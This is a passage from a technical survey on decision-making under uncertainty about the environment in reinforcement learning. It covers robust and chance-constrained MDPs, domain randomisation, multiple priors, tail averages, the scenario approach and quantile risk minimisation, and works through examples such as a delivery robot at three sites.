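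Kitamura and colleagues also show that gradient methods, which improve a policy through many small changes, can fail to reach a nearly optimal policy for general uncertainty sets, contrary to claims in earlier papers. Their counterexample has three states and two candidate environments. One policy has a worst-case cost of 0.505 and another has 0.1, but every small change to the first raises its worst-case cost, so a gradient method that starts there stays nearby. This can happen when a policy does equally badly in two environments and the changes that would help in one hurt in the other. Gradient methods do work if every policy has only one worst environment, or if the set is (s,a)-rectangular.

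When the set is a list of fixed environments, the best policy may also need memory. Grand-Clément describes a fork that the agent reaches every second step. In one environment the first action leads to a reward of 1 and the second to nothing, and in the other the rewards are reversed. The best policy without memory chooses at random every time, which guarantees an expected return of 2.37 at a discount factor of 0.9. A policy that chooses at random once, sees what happens and then sticks with the better action guarantees 4.29. This advantage disappears if the set also includes every mixture of the two environments, because the opponent can then choose a mixture in which both actions are equally good, so the agent has nothing to learn.

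### Keeping costs within budget in every environment

The worst-case return alone does not limit harm. Russel, Benosman and Van Baar (2020), in *Robust Constrained-MDPs*, combined the robust model with a safety constraint. If C(π, P) is the expected total cost of policy π under transition probabilities P, and d is the budget, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} R(\pi,P) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} C(\pi,P) \le d$$

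The two inner problems can have different answers. Suppose a robot delivers 40 parcels a day in a crowded building, with 0.5 expected collisions, and 90 in an empty building with slippery floors, with 3 expected collisions. The budget is 2 expected collisions. The crowded building is the worst for deliveries and the slippery one is the worst for collisions. A designer who checked the policy only in the crowded building would approve it, even though it exceeds the budget in the slippery one.

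Many algorithms handle a constraint by maximising reward minus a weight times the excess cost, and they raise the weight while the policy is over the cost limit. In a single known environment, the weighted cost can become part of the reward, which leaves an ordinary decision problem. With an uncertainty set, the worst-case reward may come from the crowded building and the worst-case cost from the slippery one, so no single environment produces the combined objective.

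Russel and colleagues noticed the mismatch and simplified the problem by using one of the two worst environments for both reward and cost, depending on the designer's priorities. They reasoned that reward and cost arise together in reality. The robot will meet only one environment, but the designer doesn't know which. If the algorithm uses the crowded building for both, it leaves out the three collisions. Bossens (2023), in *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, criticised the approach for not making the full constrained objective robust, and trained an adversary against reward and cost together, with cost weighted by a Lagrange multiplier.

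Adding the constraint to the objective as a weighted penalty can also fail in more basic ways. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, constructed a case with two environments in which a change of action improves the objective in one and raises the constrained cost in the other. The two effects cancel, so the algorithm stops at a policy that no small change improves, although a very different policy would be better. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* gives a two-state example in which no weight makes the penalized problem match the original, whereas in ordinary constrained problems such a weight exists under mild conditions. The paper therefore proposes an algorithm that does not use these weights.

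The 2024 paper also proposed a solution, which was to follow the gradient of either the objective or the constraint at each step, never their sum. It claimed that this was the first method guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy, but an erratum has withdrawn the guarantee because its proof relied on an identity that is false in general. The 2026 hardness results show that with several worst-case safety limits, merely deciding whether any policy satisfies them all is NP-hard. This holds even for (s,a)-rectangular sets, for which the worst-case return is tractable.

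Exact methods exist for smaller problems. Varagapriya (2025), in *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models*, rewrites the problem for s-rectangular sets as a single optimisation problem. This is hard to solve because some of its constraints contain products of two unknowns, so the experiments on when to replace an ageing machine ran under a time limit. The method considers only policies that depend on the current state alone, although a policy that changes over time can do better.

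### A constraint that fails when the dynamics change

Mankowitz and colleagues measured how well agents keep to a safety constraint when the environment changes. They trained simulated robots on six tasks, including swinging up a pole on a cart and walking on two legs. Each task had a limit on average cost per step, for example for moving the joints too fast. In the four tasks they describe in most detail, the limit was 0.1 or 0.115. The robust agents trained with three altered versions of each task, such as one with a longer or heavier pole. The researchers then tested every agent on nine or ten versions that none had trained on.

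The table gives averages over all tasks and test versions. DMPO and D4PG are the two learning algorithms the researchers adapted, and "excess cost" is the amount by which an agent exceeded its limit.

| Worst case applied to | Return, DMPO | Excess cost, DMPO | Return, D4PG | Excess cost, D4PG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 599 | 0.19 | 673 | 0.18 |
| Return only | 686 | 0.19 | 708 | 0.17 |
| Cost only | 674 | 0.12 | 684 | 0.11 |
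| Return and cost | 752 | 0.10 | 734 | 0.10 |

The agents trained without robustness exceeded their limits by more than 100%. In an earlier check, agents of this kind had learned to meet their constraints in the original environments, so the change in dynamics caused the violations. Making only the return robust hardly reduced the excess. Applying the worst case to both return and cost roughly halved it and gave the highest returns, so the added safety did not reduce reward on these altered tasks.

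Even the most robust agents exceeded their limits by 0.10 on average, about as much as the limit itself. Results varied by task. On a walker with altered thigh length, the robust agents stayed so far below the limit that Mankowitz and colleagues thought they might be too cautious.

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization*, from 2025, finds the same weakness in simpler grid-world tests, where a method trained without robustness could break its constraints in the worst case, while the robust version stayed within them. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* also addresses the move from simulation to the real world, but limits the highest cost the agent reaches at any point instead of the total.

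### What the guarantee covers

If a designer solves the robust constrained problem exactly and obtains a worst-case return of z, the policy's expected return is at least z and its expected cost is at most d in every environment in the set. As with return alone, both limits hold for the true environment with at least the probability that the set contains it.

These bounds apply to expected values, so a single run can still have a reward below z or a cost above d. They also depend on the reward and cost functions being right. If the cost function counts collisions with shelves but not with people, the bound on cost does not limit collisions with people.

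As with the missing site C, the guarantee does not cover environments outside the set. In the two-state example, low speed was guaranteed to earn at least 50.8 because the engineers assumed a breakdown rate of at most 2%. If the true rate is 10%, low speed earns 31.6. The engineers could not have learned this from the calculation, because the update includes no rate above 2%.

Mankowitz and colleagues tested their agents in versions of the environment that were not among the three used in training, so their results don't contradict the theory. The agents also had no exact guarantee for those three. During training they acted only in the original environment, and the altered simulators supplied only the next state after each action, not complete runs. Mankowitz and colleagues point out that an agent trained this way may not meet its constraint even in the altered environments used in training.

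## Averaging over environments by their probability

A designer who has probabilities for the candidate environments can average over them instead of planning for the worst one. Some researchers do this by training a policy on randomly drawn environments, and others by planning for a short, weighted list of models. A third approach, Bayes-adaptive planning, lets the policy update the probabilities while it acts.

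### Training on randomly drawn environments

In robotics, domain randomisation means training on randomly drawn simulator settings. *Physical AI* (2026) writes the objective as the expected return over the distribution of these settings, so the distribution acts as a prior.

*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) describes an early example in which Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. The detector located real objects to about 1.5 cm. But randomisation doesn't make up for everything a simulator gets wrong. Another team, working with a four-legged robot, found that they also had to improve the simulator's model of the motors.

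*GzDRL* (2026) tests two policies on a simulated drone that balances a pendulum. One trained with fixed settings, and the other trained while the drone's mass, inertia and motor response varied by up to 10%. Over 1,000 test episodes with varied settings, the second policy averaged a reward of 643, compared with 440 for the first. Its rewards also varied more from episode to episode (±232 compared with ±176).

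The choice of distribution strongly affects the resulting policy. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a policy trained across very different dynamics may behave conservatively even on the intended robot. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) studies a method that fits the distribution to recorded data from the real system. Another common method widens each parameter's range once the policy performs well enough within it. The resulting distribution reflects what the policy can handle and may bear little relation to how likely the settings are in reality.

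*Physical AI* recommends reporting performance for groups of conditions as well as the average, which can hide failure in a rare group. An average also gives little weight to the rare environments in which a proxy goal would fail.

### When averaging is as strict as the worst case

Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, compared averaging with two alternatives on a standard control problem. A controller has to keep a system near a target and is penalised for both deviations and effort. The designer runs experiments to estimate how the system responds, and can then trust the best estimate, average over a region of plausible values around it, or use a robust method that minimises the largest regret over that region.

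One of their examples shows the danger of trusting the estimate. Without control, deviations grow by 5% per step, but the designer estimates 1%. The best controller for 1% growth removes about 4.2% of the deviation at each step. The deviation in the true system therefore still grows by about 0.8% per step, and the long-run cost is infinite.

A designer who averages over a range of growth rates will avoid any controller that fails for a positive share of the range, because its average cost is infinite too. Averaging is then nearly as strict as planning for the worst case. In the delivery example, averaging is much more lenient because Fast's loss at site C is finite and lowers the average by only 8 points.

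Fujinami and colleagues prove that averaging eventually improves at the best possible rate if the designer samples from a region that shrinks suitably as data accumulate. In simulations with 500 random seeds, averaging and the robust method both stabilised the system after fewer experiments than the single-estimate method. With more data, averaging improved faster than the robust method. The proofs explain the early advantage over the single-estimate method only for the robust method. They also assume that the designer's model can represent the true system, so they don't cover a simulator that lacks some feature of the real world.

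### A weighted list of models

With a short list of candidate models, a designer can give each one a weight and look for the policy with the best weighted average return. Su and Petrik (2024), in *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming*, take the weights from expert judgement or a posterior, or treat all models as equally likely. Averaging the models' transition probabilities first and then solving the resulting single process is a different, much easier problem, and it can give a different answer.

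Suppose a robot faces two ramps and is equally likely to be in a building where it always gets over ramps or in one where it never does. After crossing the first ramp, it can stop, which is worth 6, or try the second, which is worth 10 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If the transition probabilities are averaged over the two buildings, every attempt succeeds half the time, so trying the second ramp is worth 5 and the robot stops. But a robot that has crossed the first ramp must be in the first building, where it will also cross the second. Averaged over the two buildings, going on earns 5 and stopping earns 3.

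A planner that keeps the models separate can make the same mistake if it uses the initial 50–50 weights in every state. In each state, Su and Petrik's algorithm weights each model by the joint probability that the model is true and the agent reaches that state. On a pest-control problem with 100 models, its average return was −1,067, compared with −1,915 for initial weights and −2,147 for the averaged process. A planner that knew the true model would have averaged −882. All three methods tied on two of the five test problems. The algorithm may not find the best policy, since finding it is NP-hard.

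### Policies that learn where they are

Su and Petrik use policies that depend only on the current state and the time. They prove that in some problems every such policy does worse than a policy with memory, and that the gap keeps growing for as long as the task lasts.

Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, illustrate the value of memory with a card game. A deck contains two copies of one card and one copy of another, and the player has to guess which card is doubled. If the two possibilities are equally likely, a player who guesses without looking wins half the time. A player who draws one card and guesses that it is the doubled one wins two-thirds of the time. Drawing three times, returning the card after each draw, and guessing the card that came up more often wins 74% of the time. With enough draws, the player can get as close to certainty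 as they like.

Bayes-adaptive planning looks for the best policy of this kind. As Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) explain in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, the planner includes the agent's current beliefs in the state. An action can then be worth taking for its reward, for information that later actions can use, or both. Including beliefs makes the problem very large, so most practical methods approximate. With ten physical states, a ten-step plan may have to cover about 10¹⁰ combinations of state and belief.

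Domain randomisation can produce similar behaviour if the policy has memory. *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (2025) notes that most policies trained with domain randomisation receive no explicit information about the simulator's settings, and trains a model to infer them during use. He and Xu describe a four-legged robot that infers such settings from its recent movements within a fraction of a second.

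To see the value of learning in the delivery example, suppose the robot makes ten runs at the same site, each with the returns given earlier. The company can now change the policy between runs, and it can identify the site from a single run at either driving speed.

| Total return over ten runs | Site A | Site B | Site C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast every time | 1,000 | 600 | −4,000 | 868 |
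| Careful every time | 800 | 700 | 400 | 784 |
| Halt every time | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Fast once, then the best policy for the site | 1,000 | 690 | 50 | 956.2 |
| Careful once, then the best policy for the site | 980 | 700 | 490 | 947.8 |

Both plans that learn have a higher average than any fixed policy. The averaging rule selects the one that starts with Fast. The worst-case rule still keeps the robot parked, because a careful first run at C scores 10 points less than staying still.

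Learning helps at C only because the robot survives its first run there. Suppose that a fast run at C wrecks the robot, with a return of −400, and that careful driving reveals nothing about the site. A robot that starts with Fast identifies C by crashing, so it has no runs left to use that knowledge. Its total at C is −400, the same as for a robot that cannot learn. The company would need to get the information more safely, such as through a braking test on a wet ramp before the first delivery.

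### How far the choice depends on the prior

With a single run, the averaging rule selects Fast by 86.8 to 78.4. Keep B's probability at 0.08 and let c be the probability of C, which leaves 0.92 − c for A. Fast's advantage over Careful is then

$$20(0.92 - c) - 10(0.08) - 440c = 17.6 - 460c$$

This falls to zero when c is about 3.8%. The company's estimate is 2%, so an error of less than two percentage points could change the decision. If the estimate comes from 100 earlier sites, two of which resembled C, a standard 95% confidence interval for c runs from about 0.2% to 7%, which includes values on both sides of 3.8%.

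Close to the switch, choosing the wrong policy lowers the average only slightly. If the true probability of C is 4%, Careful averages 77.6 and Fast 76.8. But the two policies still differ by 440 points at C, so a company that ends up there can lose far more from the wrong choice than the gap in averages suggests.

Bordais and Raskin prove a general limit on this sensitivity when the goal is to maximize the probability of success. Moving two percentage points of prior probability from one environment to another changes the best achievable average success rate by at most two points. The success rate in a particular environment may still change much more when the designer switches policies.

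An argument in their paper also converts a limit on the average failure rate into a worst-case limit. An environment with probability p adds p times its failure rate to the average, so its failure rate can't exceed the average divided by p. In the delivery example, the company could keep harm at C to 2% by limiting average harm to 0.04%. An average limit of 2% would allow a policy that is certain to cause harm at C, if it were harmless at A and B.

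### The least favourable prior

Halt has the highest average only if the probability that the robot is at C reaches a threshold between 67% and 75%, depending on how the remaining probability is divided between A and B. With B at 8%, the threshold is 73%. A company that follows the worst-case rule therefore makes the same choice as one that averages and thinks C is by far the most likely site.

Each prior has a highest average success probability that any policy can achieve. Bordais and Raskin prove that the lowest of these values, over all priors, equals the best worst-case success probability. A prior that gives this lowest value is called least favourable.

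The theorem assumes a finite number of environments. The agent stays in one of them throughout and isn't told which. Policies can use memory and randomize. Success means meeting a condition on the whole run, such as eventually reaching a goal. The same equality holds for discounted returns, because Grand-Clément proves that policies with memory can achieve any mixture of two other policies' returns.

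In the card game with one draw, the worst-case success probability is two-thirds. Any prior that gives each deck a probability between one-third and two-thirds is least favourable. With a more lopsided prior, the player can do better than two-thirds by ignoring the draw and guessing the more likely deck.

A worst-case guarantee may depend on choosing at random, as in the earlier example with two doors. If one door is locked and the robot can try only one, choosing by coin toss gives it a 50% chance of getting through, whichever door is locked. Under a 50–50 prior, which is the least favourable one here, no policy has a better average. Always choosing the first door has the same average, but its chance of success is 0 if that door is locked. A designer who finds the least favourable prior and then picks any policy with the best average under it may therefore lose the worst-case guarantee.

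Grand-Clément also shows that when policies can use memory, any policy that can't be beaten in every environment at once has the highest average for some set of weights. Averaging with suitable weights can therefore justify almost any sensible policy, so it matters where the weights come from.

### One probability distribution or several

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage argued that a rational person's choices imply a single probability distribution. He proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions acts as if they were maximising the probability-weighted average of how much they value each outcome. One condition, the sure-thing principle, is that when two options have the same result if some event happens, the choice between them should not depend on what that result is.

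Daniel Ellsberg challenged this in "Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms" (1961). In one of his examples, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A person draws one ball and wins a fixed prize if its colour is a winning one.

| Bet | Winning colours | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | 1/3 |
| 2 | Black | 0 to 2/3 |
| 3 | Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |
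| 4 | Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer bet 1 to bet 2, and bet 4 to bet 3. The first preference implies that black is less likely than red, and the second that black is more likely, so no single distribution fits both. Bets 3 and 4 are bets 1 and 2 with yellow added as a winning colour, so these preferences also violate the sure-thing principle. Some people, including Savage by Ellsberg's account, kept to their choices after reconsidering them in light of the axioms.

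Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler weakened Savage's conditions in "Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior" (1989). A person who meets their conditions has a set of priors Q and chooses by the lowest average over that set. Applied to policies, the rule is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{p \in Q}\ \sum_e p_e\, R(\pi, e)$$

Here $p_e$ is the probability that the prior p gives environment e. The rule is the same as averaging if Q contains one prior, and the same as the worst-case rule if Q contains every prior. In the urn example, the lowest chances of winning are 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 2/3, which match the common preferences. In the delivery example, suppose the company keeps B's probability at 8% and thinks C's is between 1% and 5%. Fast's lowest average is 71.8 and Careful's is 77.2, so the rule selects Careful. If the upper limit on C's probability were 3%, it would select Fast.

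*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Derman, Mann and colleagues, 2019) combines averaging and worst cases differently, by planning for the worst transition probabilities near the posterior average.

Savage's defenders can object that a person with several priors may abandon their own plan. Suppose someone prefers bet 4 to bet 3 and then learns that the ball isn't yellow. Bet 4 now wins only on black and bet 3 only on red. Updating every prior gives black a lowest probability of 0 and red a lowest probability of 1/3, so the person now prefers bet 3. If the ball had been yellow, both bets would have won, so the person has no reason to favor bet 4 in either case, even though they preferred it at the start. One reply is to choose a complete plan in advance and stick to it. A company already does this if it loads a policy before deployment, but not if it reconsiders after each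 report from the site.

In "Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?" (1975), John Harsanyi objects to the pure worst-case rule, maximin. He imagines someone in New York who can keep a tedious, badly paid job there or fly to a much better one in Chicago. The plane might crash, so under maximin the person should stay, however unlikely a crash is. Harsanyi thought it irrational to let very unlikely events control a decision.

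The essay responded to the philosopher John Rawls, who had used maximin to choose principles for a just society. Rawls defended maximin only for situations where people lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and would find the worst results of the other options unacceptable. The choice of job doesn't fit that description. Nor does the choice between Halt and Careful, if the company values the 30 extra points Careful earns at A and can tolerate losing 10 at C. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule also permits the flight if every prior in the set gives a crash a low enough probability.

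### A working use of several priors

In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) apply sets of priors to safety-critical software, such as the protection system of a nuclear power plant. The unknown is the probability that the software fails when it is called on. An assessor wants to know how many successful tests would justify about 99% confidence that the software will also succeed the next 46 times it is called on.

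With a uniform prior, under which all failure probabilities between 0 and 1 are equally plausible, the assessor needs 4,602 tests without a failure. But the assessor may have no evidence for the exact shape of that prior. Salako and Muhammad therefore keep only the probabilities it assigns to three ranges, with boundaries at one failure per million demands and one per 10,000. They update every prior that matches those three probabilities and use the one that gives the least confidence, which raises the required number of tests to 46,861.

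The uniform prior puts most of its probability on software that fails often, and a few thousand successful tests can rule out such software. The worst prior in the set moves that probability to a rate of about one failure in 4,200 demands. Software that reliable would often pass a few thousand tests, so the assessor needs many more to rule it out. Salako and Muhammad point out that the worst prior does not describe the assessor's beliefs, and that it changes with the claim under assessment.

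If one test fails, the required total rises to 9,229 with the uniform prior and 52,320 with the worst prior in the set. With only two ranges, no number of later successes would be enough. A prior in that set could put all of the lower range's probability on software that never fails and all of the upper range's on software that almost always fails. One failure rules out software that never fails, so with this prior the assessor would have to conclude that the software almost always fails, even after thousands of successes.

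## Allowing failure in a small share of environments

Under the worst-case rule, one very unlikely environment can decide which policy to use. Under averaging, good results in likely environments can make up for a disaster in a rare one. A chance-constrained rule lies between the two. The policy must meet a fixed standard, but it may fail in environments whose total probability is at most δ:

$$\Pr_e\left[\pi \text{ meets the standard in } e\right] \ge 1-\delta$$

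The designer then picks the best policy among those that pass. Campi and Garatti's *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization* traces constraints of this form back to the 1950s. The first versions applied a separate limit to each requirement, and later work introduced a joint limit on all of them. A policy can meet every separate limit but fail a joint limit of the same size. Suppose a robot brakes too slowly in 8% of buildings and loses its radio link in a different 8%. It meets a 10% limit on each fault, but 16% of buildings have one fault or the other.

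### Bad environments and bad runs

A chance constraint can also limit the share of bad runs within one environment. Suppose one robot has an accident in 2% of its runs in every building, while another has an accident on every run in 2% of buildings and never elsewhere. Both have an overall accident rate of 2%. Over 100 runs in a randomly chosen building, the first robot has an 87% chance of at least one accident, while the second has a 98% chance of no accidents and a 2% chance of 100. Only a limit over environments distinguishes the buildings where the second robot is safe from those where it is not.

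*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) studies the limit on bad runs, requiring the total discounted cost of a run to stay within a budget with a stated probability. The method adds the remaining budget to the agent's state and calculates the probability that the budget runs out. Because the transition probabilities are unknown, it uses the highest such probability over a confidence region. It therefore combines a chance constraint on the randomness of runs with a worst case over plausible transition probabilities. The data needed to certify a policy grow with the inverse square of its safety margin, so halving the margin from two percentage points to one takes about four times as much data.

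Most safe reinforcement learning limits only the average cost. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy that has a cost of 0 in 90 of its 100 runs and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but the average over its worst tenth of runs is 100.

They tested five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with that budget. The average cost in the worst tenth of runs was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Most of the policies also exceeded the budget when averaged over all runs. On one task, one algorithm had an average cost of only 19, but its worst tenth of runs averaged 139, and its return was 2.9, compared with about 25 for three others.

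On navigation tasks with many hazards, tightening the constraint drove return towards zero before the worst runs came within budget, even when the constraint targeted those runs directly. In simulated running tasks, several methods kept the worst runs within budget and still earned high returns. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that this works when runs that are both safe and productive are common. With their own method, at least 99.5% of test runs were safe on two of the running tasks. On one navigation task, only 7% of runs were safe and had a high return. The running and navigation tasks also differ in other ways, so the experiments do not establish what caused the difference in results.

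The navigation tests generate a new layout for every run, so some of the variation between runs comes from differences between layouts. This variation is ordinary chance for a robot that meets a new layout each time, but it would be uncertainty about the environment for a robot that stayed in one unknown layout.

### Percentile optimisation

*Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (Delage and Mannor, 2010) applies the chance constraint to return. In the delivery example, this rule selected Fast when the required probability was 90%, Careful at 95% and Halt at 99%. Financial analysts call the return guaranteed with the required probability value at risk.

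The calculation is manageable when the transition probabilities are known and the uncertainty about rewards follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. A policy's return is a weighted sum of the rewards, so it is Gaussian too, and the level it meets with a required probability is the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Suppose one policy has a mean return of 100 with a standard deviation of 30, and another has a mean of 90 with a standard deviation of 10. For a required probability of 90%, the multiple is 1.28, so the first policy's return is at least 61.6 with that probability and the second's is at least 77.2. The first policy is better only if the required probability is below about 69%.

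Percentile optimisation is NP-hard for general uncertainty about rewards or transitions. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe an approximation by Delage and Mannor for transition probabilities with a Dirichlet prior, a standard way to express uncertainty about probabilities that add up to 1. The approximation improves with more observations, but finding its best policy is still difficult, partly because the percentile of a total return can't be calculated from the percentiles of the rewards at each step.

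*Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) applies the percentile rule to planning for slow-onset disasters, where both costs and transitions are uncertain.

### Counting how bad the failures are

The main weakness of a percentile is that it ignores how bad the excluded results are. In the delivery example, Fast would still guarantee a return of 100 with 90% probability even if its return at C fell from −400 to −4 million.

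The tail average includes those results. If $F_\pi^{-1}(u)$ is the return at the u-th quantile for policy π, counting up from the worst, then

$$\text{CVaR}_\delta(\pi) = \frac{1}{\delta}\int_0^{\delta} F_\pi^{-1}(u)\,du$$

The worst 10% in the delivery example is all of C (2%) and all of B (8%):

| Policy | Return guaranteed with 90% probability | Average over the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | (0.02 × (−400) + 0.08 × 60) / 0.10 = −32 |
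| Careful | 80 | (0.02 × 40 + 0.08 × 70) / 0.10 = 64 |
| Halt | 50 | 50 |

Fast is best by the percentile and Careful is best by the tail average, although both measures use the same 10%. The tail average is never higher than the percentile for the same share, so a policy whose tail average meets a standard also meets the chance constraint.

The tail average is also an ordinary average under a more pessimistic prior. Here that prior assigns 20% to C, 80% to B and zero to A. Among priors that raise no site's probability more than tenfold, it gives each driving policy its lowest average. The tail average is therefore a special case of Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule in which the original prior and the chosen share determine the set of priors.

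Designers may still have a reason to use percentiles, because the tail average requires an estimate of the return at C, and the most damaging environments often have the least data. If estimates for Fast at C range from −200 to −4,000, its tail average ranges from 8 to −752. The percentile requires only the judgement that the result at C is worse than the standard. The uncertainty doesn't affect the choice here, because Fast would have to earn more than 80 at C to overtake Careful.

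### Meeting the standard in every sampled environment

When there are too many environments to list, even checking a chance constraint can be hard, because the designer has to add up the probability of every environment where a policy fails. The scenario approach replaces the full set with a random sample. In *Decision making in an uncertain environment*, Campi and Calafiore have the designer draw N environments, find the best decision that meets the standard in all of them, and use a theorem to bound how often that decision will fail elsewhere.

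A case with one decision variable shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a designer must set a robot's top speed, and each building has a maximum safe speed. The fastest setting that is safe in all the sampled buildings is the lowest of their maximums. This setting is unsafe in more than 1% of buildings only if the sample missed the 1% with the lowest maximums. Each draw misses them with probability 0.99, so N independent draws all miss them with probability 0.99ᴺ, which is just under one in a million for N = 1,375.

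Campi and Garatti prove a general version, which also lets the designer discard some of the sampled environments. The decision fails in at most a share δ of environments, with confidence 1 − β, if

$$\binom{k+d-1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k+d-1}\binom{N}{i}\,\delta^{\,i}(1-\delta)^{N-i} \le \beta$$

Here d is the number of decision variables and k is the number of discarded environments. With d = 1 and k = 0, the condition reduces to (1 − δ)ᴺ ≤ β, as in the speed example.

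δ is the share of environments in which failure is allowed, and β is the chance that the sample was misleading. Increasing confidence requires relatively few extra samples. With δ at 1%, reducing β from one in a million to one in a trillion raises N from 1,375 to 2,750. With β at one in a million, reducing δ from 1% to 0.1% raises N from 1,375 to 13,809.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The draws must be independent and come from the distribution that defines the permitted share.
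- The standard must be convex in each environment, meaning that any blend of two acceptable decisions is also acceptable.
- The problem must have a single best solution for any finite sample.
- The final decision must fail in every environment that the designer discarded.

The designer doesn't need to know the distribution if the sample consists of real observations from it. The required sample size depends on the number of decision variables, not on the number of unknown features in each environment. For ten variables, failure allowed in 1% of environments and 99.99% confidence, the formula requires about 2,600 draws, while an earlier and looser bound by Campi and Calafiore requires 12,459.

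If the designer keeps every draw, the result can be much more cautious than the chance constraint requires. Suppose 0.5% of buildings have icy ramps that are safe only at walking pace. A 1% constraint allows the designer to ignore them, but a sample of 1,375 buildings has a 99.9% chance of including at least one, which would limit the robot to walking pace everywhere. With 20,000 draws, the designer would expect about 100 icy buildings and can discard 130 draws under the formula, so a higher speed would usually be possible.

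Campi and Garatti show the benefit of discarding environments in a prediction problem. They fit a curved strip to 2,000 data points, each representing an environment. The strip should be narrow but still contain most future points.

| Points discarded | Width of strip | Guaranteed limit on the share of future points outside |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.08 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 4.32 | 3.1% |
| 50 | 2.84 | 6.8% |
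| 90 | 2.06 | 9.7% |

The first ten discards reduce the width by 29%, and the last forty reduce it by about the same proportion. A designer can use the whole table to compare the widths at each level of caution before choosing the share of environments in which to allow failure.

The theorem does not generally cover neural networks, because blending the weights of two safe networks can produce an unsafe one. If a policy is already fixed, designers can test it on new draws, which does not require convexity. If it passes in 1,375 new environments, the formula for one variable gives the same guarantee. Campi and Calafiore also give a test that estimates the failure share itself. Estimating it to within one percentage point, with a one-in-a-million chance of error, takes about 72,500 draws. That may still be practical, because each draw only requires testing the policy, not optimising it further.

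### When a worst case stands in for a percentile

Percentiles are hard to optimise directly, so researchers often plan for the worst case inside a credible region instead. The resulting guarantee is valid but can be far too low. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2023) shows this in a problem with a single step and no choice of action. The step has three possible outcomes, with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The posterior over their probabilities is Dirichlet(10, 10, 1), with means of about 48%, 48% and 5%. The designer wants a return that the true environment will reach with 80% probability.

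The two good outcomes have the same reward, so the return depends only on the probability q of the bad one and equals 0.25 − 1.25q. Under this posterior, q is below 7.7% with probability 80%, so the return is above about 0.153 with the same probability. The paper reports 0.17 for this percentile. At the worst point of the credible region, q is 18%, so the guaranteed return is 0.025.

The posterior probability that q is above 18% is less than 2%, so the designer asked for 80% confidence and in effect got 98%. This is partly because the region has to allow for errors in every direction, including shifts between the two good outcomes, which don't affect the return. Lobo and colleagues show that such regions can also grow with the number of states. Their alternative takes a percentile over posterior samples at each planning step, without building a region. The result is still only a lower bound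 on the true percentile, but it is closer.

### Quantiles over training domains

Machine learning researchers have applied the percentile rule to models trained on data from several sources, or domains, such as different hospitals. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, assume that the training and test domains are draws from the same distribution. Each model has an average error, or risk, in each domain. They choose the model that minimises the α-quantile of these risks:

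$$\min_f\ t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr_e\left[\mathcal{R}^e(f) \le t\right] \ge \alpha$$

Setting α = 1 gives the worst case, ignoring domains with zero probability. Setting α = 0.5 gives the median, which equals the average if the risks are distributed symmetrically. A designer can therefore move between typical and worst-case performance by changing α.

With only a few training domains, the highest observed risk may be well below the highest risk in new domains. The algorithm therefore fits a smooth curve to the observed risks, with a tail that extends beyond the largest of them. At high α, a model whose risk varies between domains scores badly even if all its observed risks are low.

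Eastwood and colleagues tested the quantile method on separating low from high handwritten digits in coloured images. Colour predicted the answer 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test domain. Shape predicted it 75% of the time in all three. Colour predicted the answer better than shape even in the worse training domain, so planning for the worst observed domain gave no reason to use shape. A method of that kind scored 29% on the test, and ordinary training scored 28%. The quantile method scored 71% when it began with a period of ordinary training, and 53% without one.

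In another experiment, the domains were camera traps photographing wild animals, with 243 for training and 48 for testing. Lower risk is better.

| Training objective | Average risk | Median | 90th percentile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Quantile, α = 0.5 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
| Quantile, α = 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| Quantile, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

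The quantile method also improved the average, which the theory does not predict. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the 48 test cameras may have been too few to be representative, or harder than the training cameras. On a molecular dataset with over 40,000 test domains, the most cautious setting reduced the worst risk from 16.04 to 7.16 and raised the average risk from 0.051 to 0.053.

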